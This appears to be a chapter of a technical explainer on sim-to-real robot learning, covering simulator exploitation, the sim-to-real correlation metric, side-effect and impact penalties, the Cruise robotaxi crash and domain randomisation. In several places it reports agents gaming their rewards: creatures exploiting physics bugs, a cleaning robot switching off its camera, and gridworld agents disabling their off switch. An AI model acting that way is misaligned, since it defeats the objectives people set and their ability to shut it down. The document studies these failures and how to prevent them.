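The bias is never negative. In any draw of n worlds, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, because that policy is one of the candidates. Over many draws, the truly best policy's scores average out to its true value, so the highest scores can't average less than that. They average more if another policy sometimes scores higher by luck.

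Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that somebody must adjust without knowing whether it stands on Mars or Venus. When the planet was drawn at random 30 times, the bias was about 0.9 metres in the height of the shot. The bias shrinks as the number of draws grows, which is one argument for domain randomisation.

The proof assumes that the real world is drawn from the same range as the simulated ones. If every simulated world leaves out the same thing, such as the falling voltage of a battery, adding more simulated worlds won't help. The result also holds only on average, so a particular policy can still do better on the robot than in the simulator.

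Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the best real-world policy by at most twice the simulation lemma's limit, because the simulator may underestimate the return of the best real-world policy and overestimate the return of the one selected. With the numbers used above, that is about 18 percent of the maximum return. The guarantee is useful only if the simulator is accurate for everything a policy might do, but engineers usually check its accuracy only for ordinary movements.

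### Faults that training finds

Simulator exploitation happens when a policy scores well by using a simulator error that doesn't exist in reality. The survey *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes an early hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the highest-scoring solutions in simulation often depend on effects that the simulator models badly. Reinforcement learning can find such an error by accident because it reinforces any action that raises the return, including one that triggers the error.

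*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them on how well they swam. His simulator's time-step errors were small at normal speeds but built up when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

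In a later project on soft robots, the program saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the program detected the collision and pushed them back up. This upward force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number did not fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

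Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection can't show how common exploitation is. It also includes creatures that did something physically possible but unwanted, such as growing tall and falling over to gain speed. A perfect simulator wouldn't have prevented that, because the fault was in how the creatures were scored.

The same thing happens with modern software. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot and a matching simulation in MuJoCo. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards by jittering the robot's feet very rapidly, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The team changed the settings for the softness and damping of the simulated contacts, then checked the result by sending fast, jerky commands to the simulated motors and watching whether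 the robot still slid along the ground. This test takes little effort, but somebody has to know which fault to look for.

In Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, the robot is a soft fish that swims by bending its tail with one motor. The team deliberately used a very simple model of the water, in which thrust depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that moment:

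v = A · 2πf, and thrust grows with v²

Here v is the tail's peak speed, A is its stroke size and f is the number of beats per second. A 20-degree stroke once a second gives the same v as a 2-degree flutter ten times a second, so the simulator treats them the same. A real fish gets much of its thrust from the swirls of water that a wide stroke creates.

A policy that controlled the motor directly learned to flutter the tail. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the stroke smaller and the beat faster to reach the same speed. The water model had been fitted to beats of one to four per second, but only 44 percent of the power in this policy's tail motion was below four beats per second.

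The team then limited what the policy could do. Instead of moving the tail directly, the new policy set the size, rate and offset of a smooth rhythm, with a fixed cap on the rate. In simulation, 97 percent of its tail motion now fell within the range where the water model had been fitted. Without further training, the real fish came within five centimetres of 11 of 22 targets in an outdoor pool when nobody disturbed it. That is a moderate success rate, but the simulator had no model of the fish's wake and a very poor model of its motor. The team expected the fluttering policy to fail on the real fish but never tested it.

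Many exploits may go unnoticed because nobody measures them. Abuelsamen suggests that researchers who train robot hands should report how deeply the fingers sink into an object throughout each run, but leave that measurement out of the reward. A policy trained on the measurement might just learn to satisfy it.

### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how an exploit distorted comparisons between policies. They used LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and a simulator called Habitat. The robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room. At each step, it could turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps.

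The researchers trained nine policies in simulated buildings, with different sensors and simulator settings. They then arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each policy attempted the same five routes in each layout, three times in the real room and three times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

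When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many game engines do this to make characters easier for people to steer. Some policies learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, but the real robot had bump sensors that made it stop on contact. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line, even if that line cut through a wall, so some routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible route.

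To measure how well simulated results predicted real ones, Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated across policies:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are policy i's scores in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages of those scores over all the policies. The SRCC is 1 if plotting real scores against simulated ones gives points exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

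The team calculated it for the success rate and for a path score that also rewards short routes. They first used the settings of a 2019 navigation competition held entirely in Habitat, then turned sliding off without changing the policies.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC, path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by path score, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

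With sliding enabled, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely, so the simulated scores were too close together to predict much. Eight of the nine policies also had better path scores in simulation than in reality. The ninth scored 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 on the real robot.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried eleven levels of motor noise, each with sliding turned on and off, and kept the combination with the highest SRCC for these same nine policies. They were again choosing the best of many imperfect scores, and they didn't test the chosen settings on new policies or another robot. The best noise level was zero, although real motors are noisy, which suggests that their noise model was wrong.

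Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously on real robots, but their average results are less dramatic. Among the policies that used a colour camera, the one trained with sliding on had a real-world path score of 0.61, while the two trained with sliding off scored 0.33 and 0.44. The policies also trained with different amounts of noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The evidence that sliding made the simulator a poor predictor of real-world performance is much stronger than the evidence that it made the policies worse.

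### Is it enough to rank policies correctly?

Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts which policies will do better than others on the robot. A simulator that overrates every policy by 20 percentage points meets this standard, because it still ranks the policies in the right order.

The condition for this to work is easy to write down. Let e be the simulator's error for a policy, meaning its simulated return minus its real return. If A is really the better policy, the simulator puts the two in the right order as long as

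e(B) − e(A) < J_real(A) − J_real(B)

When a simulator is used to compare two policies, an error that changes both policies' simulated scores equally doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking is wrong only if errors raise the worse policy's score, relative to the better one's, by more than the real difference between them.

Recent tests of robot arms show that simulators often meet this condition. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.98. Its results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real trials of those tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a world model as the simulator, found a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 across eight policies.

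In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, one policy succeeded in 40 percent of real trials and 37.5 percent of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 35 percent of real trials and 73.75 percent of simulated ones. The simulator overestimated the second policy's success rate by much more than the five-point real difference, so the worse policy ranked higher.

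Ranking two nearly equal policies in the wrong order does little harm, but ordinary rank correlation ignores this. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses a measure that weights each wrong ordering by how much the two policies differ in reality, then averages the worst such mistake for each policy. The measure comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which also found that simulated results tracked real ones closely.

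The policies in that 2024 project learned from data recorded on real robots, and *RoboWorld* likewise used its simulator only to test finished policies. In both cases, the policies therefore could not have learned to exploit the simulator's faults during training. A policy trained in the same simulator that judges it is more likely to have an error that other policies don't share.

Lupu and colleagues tested this harder case with their four-legged robot. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation and chose about ten to run on the real robot, with simulated speeds evenly spread from 13 to 23 centimetres a second. All of them walked in the right direction, so the simulator was useful, but the fastest policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. Part of the change in ranking may be chance, because they ran each policy for ten minutes and cables sometimes tangled the robot.

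Ranking is harder still during training. Each update compares slight variations of the same policy, whose real differences may be tiny, so even a small error can push the update in the wrong direction. A good SRCC also applies only to the policies that researchers have already tested. If further training produces a policy that exploits the simulator in a new way, the old correlation won't reveal it. Correct ranking is therefore a good reason to use a simulator to choose among finished policies, especially when they were trained elsewhere and differ a lot, but a much weaker reason to trust whatever policy wins after long training in that simulator.

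Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to use. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested the safety of three policies on a simulated and a real robot arm, with 30 runs for each policy in each of four settings. Simulation was generally a good guide to which policy was safer, but the correlation between simulated and real rates of safety violations was only 0.09. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and in reality. The simulator therefore revealed a real danger, but it didn't reliably estimate how often such accidents would happen.

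## Side effects that the simulator and the reward leave out

The robot arm opened the drawer, which was its task, but knocked an object over on the way. This side effect occurred in both simulation and reality, so more accurate physics would not have changed the arm's behaviour.

### Side effects, exploits and bad rewards

A side effect is a change the robot makes to the world that the task did not require and the reward did not count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the quickest path goes through the vase, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many breakable things to list.

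Some side effects are harmless, but Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette but doesn't have to break a vase to cross a room.

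Two other failures look similar to side effects. In simulator exploitation, the robot learns a behaviour that works only in the simulator. For example, Lupu and colleagues' robot jittered its feet, which moved it forward in simulation but not in reality. With a badly specified reward, the robot earns a high score in reality too, but does the task itself wrongly.

| What happens | Does the robot do the intended task in reality? | Would a perfect simulator prevent it? | Name |
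|---|---|---|---|
| A robot jitters its feet and moves forward only in simulation | No | Yes | Simulator exploitation |
| A cleaning robot, rewarded for finding no mess, switches off its camera | No | No | Badly specified reward |
| A robot delivers the box and breaks the vase | Yes | Not unless the reward counts the vase | Side effect |

In their cleaning robot example, Amodei and colleagues trace both the switched-off camera and the broken vase to a wrong objective. Whether a failure is a side effect therefore depends on what people consider the task. A robot that spills half the water from a cup it is carrying has done the task badly. If it delivers the full cup but pushes a laptop off the table, the fallen laptop is a side effect.

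Suppose a walking robot reaches its goal on time but stamps, wears out its gears and cracks the floor tiles. The cracked tiles are a side effect, and so is the gear wear, since the robot's body is part of the world it changes. But if the engineers wanted a robot that could walk every day for a year and the gears fail after a month, the robot has not done the task, and the reward left out part of what they wanted.

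The stamping could have several causes. The simulated floor may have been too springy and returned energy that real tiles absorb. In that case, the gait began as simulator exploitation, even though it still gets the real robot to its goal. Or the engineers may have given too much reward for lifting the feet high. More than one explanation can apply to the same gait, and it's worth finding out which do because they need different fixes. A more realistic floor would remove the advantage of stamping in the first case but not in the second.

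### Nothing breaks in most simulators

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) observes that most simulators neither model nor measure the damage a robot would do. A typical simulated vase is a rigid shape with a mass, so it doesn't break when it falls off a table. Similarly, a simulated gear has no wear after a million steps.

In simulation, the reward can depend only on what the simulator tracks. Two policies that differ only in what it leaves out, such as the cracks and wear they would cause, therefore earn the same return, and if the more destructive one is even slightly faster, it earns more. Suppose the robot gets a single reward on arrival, the policy runs 50 times a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Arriving half a second sooner by going through a vase instead of around it multiplies the return by 1/0.99²⁵, an increase of about 29 percent, so training will favour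 the shortcut.

Training on a physical robot wouldn't automatically teach it to avoid breaking a vase, because a reward that ignores vases stays the same when a real one breaks. But someone has to clean up the broken vase and will probably rewrite the reward. In simulation, thousands of robots can break objects for the equivalent of months without anyone noticing.

The simulator and the reward need separate fixes. A penalty for breaking a vase has no effect in a simulator where vases can't break. If the vase can break but the reward ignores it, the policy still breaks it, but engineers can at least see the damage in simulation before they put the policy on a robot.

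Balaji and colleagues built software that makes such counting possible in two existing simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses health through rough contact. In one of the simulators, heat, cold and liquids can harm it too. For contact, the damage in one time step is

damage = Λ · max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0)

F₁ is the sum of the contact force components along the object's acceleration, as in a collision, and F₂ is the sum of the rest, as when a gripper squeezes something that doesn't move. The weights α and β reflect how sensitive the object is to each. E is the load the object can bear unharmed, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that load. An egg, for example, has a low E and a high Λ.

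They then tested GR00T on simulated household tasks without training it further on those tasks. GR00T is a model from the chip company NVIDIA that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
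| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the middle column. The right-hand column depends on damage limits that people set by hand for each object, so stricter or looser limits would change it. Still, a badly chosen limit alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 92 to 4 percent.

### Penalties on force, energy and jerky motion

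Most engineers use a cheaper remedy that needs no model of damage. They subtract points for effort and abruptness, typically with terms like these, added up over all the joints:

penalty = w₁ Σ τ² + w₂ Σ |τ · q̇| + w₃ Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²

Here τ is a joint's torque and q̇ is the speed at which it turns, so their product is the motor's mechanical power. The last term grows with the difference between each command and the one before it. The engineers choose the weights w. This works rather well for the stamping robot, because stamping takes high torque and sudden commands, and a gentler gait does less damage to both the gears and the tiles.

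But the penalty measures motor effort, which is a poor guide to the harm a robot does. Sliding a 300-gram glass off a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 0.9 newtons, while lifting a two-kilogram pan takes about 20. A penalty on force therefore discourages the robot from lifting the pan, which may be its job, far more than from pushing the glass onto the floor. The formula also treats ten newtons the same whether the robot applies it to a steel pot, which it won't damage, or an egg, which it will probably break. Increasing the penalty weights doesn't help either, because at some point the policy scores best by standing still.

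Balaji and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty for the damage itself from the reward. A simulated robot trained from scratch with this penalty to place a plate succeeded without damage in more than 80 percent of runs, compared with almost none when it trained on the task reward alone. Further training with the penalty raised the safe success rate from 20 to 100 percent for moving a cup of water, but only from 13 to 33 percent for putting a cereal box on a shelf. The method only covers kinds of damage that somebody has modelled, so it wouldn't stop a robot from blocking a fire exit.

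### Penalising impact in general

Some researchers have therefore looked for a way to penalise any unnecessary change, so that designers wouldn't have to list harms. *Concrete Problems* called this an impact regulariser. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) shows that if a robot could keep everything its reward doesn't mention exactly as it was, any gain in reward would be a real gain for the people it works for, but it also notes that holding a large and unknown set of things constant is very difficult.

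Krakovna and colleagues write such a penalty in a general form. At each step, the robot receives

task reward − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

Here, d measures how far the robot's surroundings have departed from the baseline state, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the half-second saved by breaking a vase but not the reward for making an omelette.

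A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This fails once the robot has done anything irreversible. Breaking one vase makes return impossible and raises the penalty to its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, covers every possible state of the surroundings. It compares how easily the robot could reach each state from the current one with how easily it could have done so from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss in reachability across all states. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps rising.

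Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. They give the robot a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could do on them. They call this attainable utility preservation, or AUP:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the robot could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the sum in the denominator keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever units the goals are measured in, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

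Suppose the robot could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the robot can't get it out again, leaves the first at 10 and cuts the second to 4. The change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3, so with λ at 0.67 the robot loses about 0.2 points. If it pushes the crate somewhere it can still be moved, the penalty might be a tenth of that.

Turner and colleagues argue that random goals can protect things people care about because spilled paint or a broken machine makes a great many goals harder to achieve, probably including the designer's true goal. In their experiments, five random goals were enough.

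### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline matters a great deal because other people and machines also change the world. A robot that compares the world with its starting state may try to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so a robot with this baseline takes it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

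Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted avoids that problem, but it can lead the robot to undo its own work. In the second example, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

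AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which the two groups call the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot receives one penalty for moving the vase, when it moves it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Delayed harm needs an extra calculation, because a vase that the robot has just placed on a moving belt is still whole. Both groups handle this by predicting what would follow if the robot did nothing from then on.

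Turner and colleagues tested the options in five gridworlds, small game boards where a simulated robot moves from square to square. The crate test comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier set of such games.

| Penalty | Crate stuck in corner | Person bumped | Off switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet on its way to a person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Happens | Happens | Happens | Avoided | Avoided |
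| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Avoided | Avoided | Happens | Happens | Avoided |
| AUP, starting state | Avoided | Avoided | Happens | Avoided | Happens |
| AUP, inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Happens | Avoided |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The off-switch column shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. A robot that disables its off switch can pursue every goal for longer, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopts the stepwise baseline and counts gains, so the bottom row is better evidence about baselines than about auxiliary goals. The version in that row also had a perfect model of the game and looked nine steps ahead, whereas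 a simpler version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch.

### Objections to impact penalties

Doing nothing isn't always safe or neutral. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues imagine one driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The robot isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the penalty compares the spill with a crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards the robot for keeping possible later tasks achievable.

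Exact relative reachability is also too slow to compute, because it compares every pair of states, and a million states make a trillion pairs. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) reduced the computation AUP needs by using a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, where side effects are disruptions to patterns of green cells that the reward ignores. In the task where the surroundings kept changing on their own, AUP earned 111 percent of the ordinary policy's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. It caused about three-quarters of the ordinary policy's side effects in another task, and in a third task it caused 63 percent and earned less reward.

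A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in those two weaker tasks, where little changed unless the robot changed it. In the task where the surroundings changed on their own, the robot usually wandered about and earned no reward under the cruder penalty. This agrees with the sushi example and suggests that AUP's added complexity helps mainly in places with other people or machines.

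The right strength for the penalty, λ, is also not known in advance. In SafeLife, the robot became more cautious as λ rose and finally stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee requires some way to recognise such an outcome when it occurs.

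When a robot is trained in simulation, relative reachability and AUP can account only for states that the simulator represents. If a simulated vase can't break, a robot that knocks it over can stand it up again, so almost every goal remains achievable and the penalty is close to zero. A general impact penalty may spare engineers from listing every harm in the reward, but someone still has to make the simulated vases breakable. Predictions of what would happen if the robot did nothing must also come from a model, so they contain its errors.

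### Evidence from physical robots

The results above for relative reachability and AUP all come from gridworlds and a video game. Narrower methods, which start from harms people have already identified, have results on hardware.

Balaji and colleagues tested a Franka Panda, a common research arm, on two tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. Its policies learned in simulation by imitating people who steered the robot by remote control. One policy learned from ordinary demonstrations, the other from a set that excluded episodes in which an object lost more than five points of health. In 20 real runs each, the ordinary policy behaved unsafely 75 percent of the time and the filtered one 15 percent. They completed the task about equally often, in 70 and 75 percent of runs. The damage model had therefore captured some of the real danger, although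 the improvement came from better demonstrations and not from a penalty in the reward.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only in combination, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. The method divides a shared penalty among the robots according to how much each could have done to reduce it. In a test with two small wheeled TurtleBots making deliveries, the share of states with side effects fell from 40 to 10 percent, and the layout made some side effects unavoidable. However, a central monitor was given the harmful situations and the penalty for each in advance.

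Robots could learn about side effects from people. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses when to ask a person about possible side effects and in what form, then learns a penalty from the answers. The method was tested only in simulation.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 metres) along a San Francisco street. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. A human driver hit the woman first, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, before any remote operator could look at the scene, it started moving again to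 pull over, reaching 7.7 miles an hour with the woman underneath.

According to Cruise, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was supposed to leave the traffic lane. An error in its map added to the problem, because the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped when it detected that a wheel was slipping. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told the road-safety regulator NHTSA that the software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a crash.

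The pullover resembles the vase example because a manoeuvre with a sensible purpose caused terrible unintended harm. But Cruise's engineers almost certainly cared about pedestrians, and the car was acting on wrong information about what had happened. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. Even an enormous penalty for dragging a person would not have stopped the car, because its software had no record of a person there.

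Neither Cruise's summary of the technical findings nor Koopman's timeline traces the mistake to a simulator. Simulated tests could have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to put a person under the car and had reproduced how the car's body blocks its sensors there. Cruise staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical".

Engineers learn about harms they hadn't imagined largely from accident reports. But two reports that Cruise filed with NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report.

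### Trucks that drive in the same track

Self-driving trucks could damage roads by steering too precisely. Human drivers drift a little within their lane, which spreads the load of their tyres across the asphalt. Software that keeps every truck in the exact centre of the lane sends the tyres over the same strips each time, and the repeated loads can press ruts into the surface.

Suppose a tyre is 30 centimetres wide and a truck's sideways position varies with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. The tyre then covers the middle of the wheel track in about 45 percent of passes. If software cuts the standard deviation to 5 centimetres, the tyre covers the middle in more than 99 percent of passes, which more than doubles the load on that strip. The depth of any rut would also depend on the asphalt, the temperature, and the weight and speed of the trucks.

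A hand-written steering program would cause the same wear if it held the lane as precisely, so the problem can arise without simulation. But engineers can't discover it in a driving simulator where the road never wears, and a reward for staying in the centre encourages the precise steering that causes it. A penalty on jerky steering wouldn't help, because these trucks already steer smoothly. A stepwise impact penalty would probably miss the problem too, because each truck changes the road by almost nothing and the damage comes from thousands of trucks together, much like the warehouse robots in their corridor.

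Once somebody has thought of the problem, though, it is easy to fix by having each truck aim for a slightly different line. If the trucks in this example spread evenly over 60 centimetres, a tyre would cover the middle of the track in about half of all passes, close to the figure for human drivers.

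## Domain randomisation: training across many different simulators

Domain randomisation is a popular remedy for simulator errors such as the wrong friction or motor delay. Engineers train a single policy across many simulated worlds whose properties vary at random, instead of looking for one correct simulator. This keeps the policy from depending on one particular value of friction or mass. If the worlds vary enough, the real one may be just another case the policy can handle.

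### How the training works

The engineers begin by choosing which properties to vary and how far. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table and varied 95 numbers, including these:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
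| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 73 to 77 cm |

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random value for every property, which gives one simulated world.
2. Run the policy in that world until the run ends, without changing the values.
3. Use the rewards to adjust the policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Draw a new world and start again.

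Some properties vary during a run on a real robot, so they have to vary during a simulated run too. Peng's team randomly chose a new delay between actions and new sensor noise at every step. They sampled masses, damping and friction on a logarithmic scale, which makes half the default mass as likely as double.

Ordinary training maximises the expected return in one world. Domain randomisation maximises its average over all of them:

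maximise E[ J_w(π) ], with world w drawn at random from the chosen ranges

Here J_w(π) is the expected return of policy π in world w.

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish two kinds of randomisation. Visual randomisation varies what the cameras record, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds. Dynamics randomisation varies how things move by changing masses, friction and contact forces. A policy loses nothing by learning to ignore the colour of a table, which has no bearing on how a robot should pick up a cup. But friction does affect the way the robot should pick it up, so a policy that treats all surfaces alike will handle some of them badly.

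### Gripping an object when friction is unknown

Suppose two fingers hold a 1 kg object by pressing on it from opposite sides. If each finger presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, friction can support a weight of up to 2μF. The object weighs mg, so each finger has to press with at least

F = mg / (2μ)

This comes to 6.1 newtons at a friction of 0.8, 9.8 newtons at 0.5 and 16.4 newtons at 0.3.

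A policy trained only at a friction coefficient of 0.8, with a penalty on effort, learns to press with just over 6.1 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.5, that grip can support only about 620 grams, so the robot drops the object.

Now suppose the engineers train the policy on every friction value from 0.3 to 0.8. If the penalty on effort is small and the policy can't infer the friction, it learns to press with 16.4 newtons every time. It no longer drops anything, but it crushes any object that breaks at 12 newtons, including one with a friction of 0.5 that it could have held safely with 9.8.

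Making the simulated object breakable helps only partly. No safe grip can hold the object if the friction coefficient is below 0.41, so the best policy presses with just under 12 newtons and drops the object in worlds with lower friction. If friction is spread evenly over the range, this policy holds the object in about 78 percent of all the simulated worlds.

### Average case or worst case?

Engineers can instead train for the least favourable world:

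maximise min J_w(π), where the minimum is over all worlds w in the range

Liu and David call this approach robust reinforcement learning. In the grip example, let the robot earn 1 point for holding an unbreakable object and lose 0.05 points for every newton of grip force. With friction spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, the average return for a force F between 6.1 and 16.4 newtons is

(0.8 − 4.9/F) / 0.5 − 0.05F

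The first term is the share of simulated worlds in which the grip holds. The total is highest at a grip force of 14 newtons, where the robot drops the object in the slipperiest 10 percent of worlds. Training for the worst case gives a grip force of 16.4 newtons, and the robot doesn't drop the object in any of them.

However, the worst case depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the range extends down to 0.2, holding the object in every world takes 24.5 newtons. The penalty for gripping that hard exceeds the point earned for holding on, so the policy with the best worst case is not to grip at all. Training for the average still produces a grip of about 12.8 newtons, which holds the object in 69 percent of worlds. When the ranges are guesses, training for the average is usually more practical, but it offers little protection if the real surface is one of the slippery ones.

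Adversarial training searches for difficult cases instead of relying on random sampling to find them. Liu and David describe a version by Pinto and colleagues in which one policy learns the robot's task while a second, the adversary, learns to disturb the robot. Robot policies trained this way coped better with changes in mass and friction. The force the adversary can apply must be limited, because unlimited force would make any task impossible.

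### Random colours and patterns

Adding noise to a simulator is an old idea, as the Khepera experiments showed, but two projects in 2017 did much to establish modern domain randomisation. The first dealt only with vision: Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. Sadeghi and Levine had earlier flown a small drone through real hallways after training it on varied simulated scenes, but that task needed much less precision.

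All the training pictures came from a simple renderer that wasn't designed to produce realistic images. The table, floor, robot and objects had a new pattern in every picture: a plain random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard. The lights and camera angle changed too, and up to ten other objects lay on the table as distractions.

Tobin's team tested the networks on 480 photographs of eight geometric shapes, such as cones and pyramids. The estimated positions were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. Standard planning software controlled the arm, so the experiment tested vision, not whether a policy could cope with errors in the simulator's physics.

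The team also left out parts of the method one at a time.

| Training pictures | Average error, object alone | Average error, cluttered table |
|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm |
| No added image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No distracting objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm |

A network trained without clutter couldn't ignore it later, however many colours it was trained on. Accuracy also dropped sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different patterns.

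### A robot arm that pushes a puck

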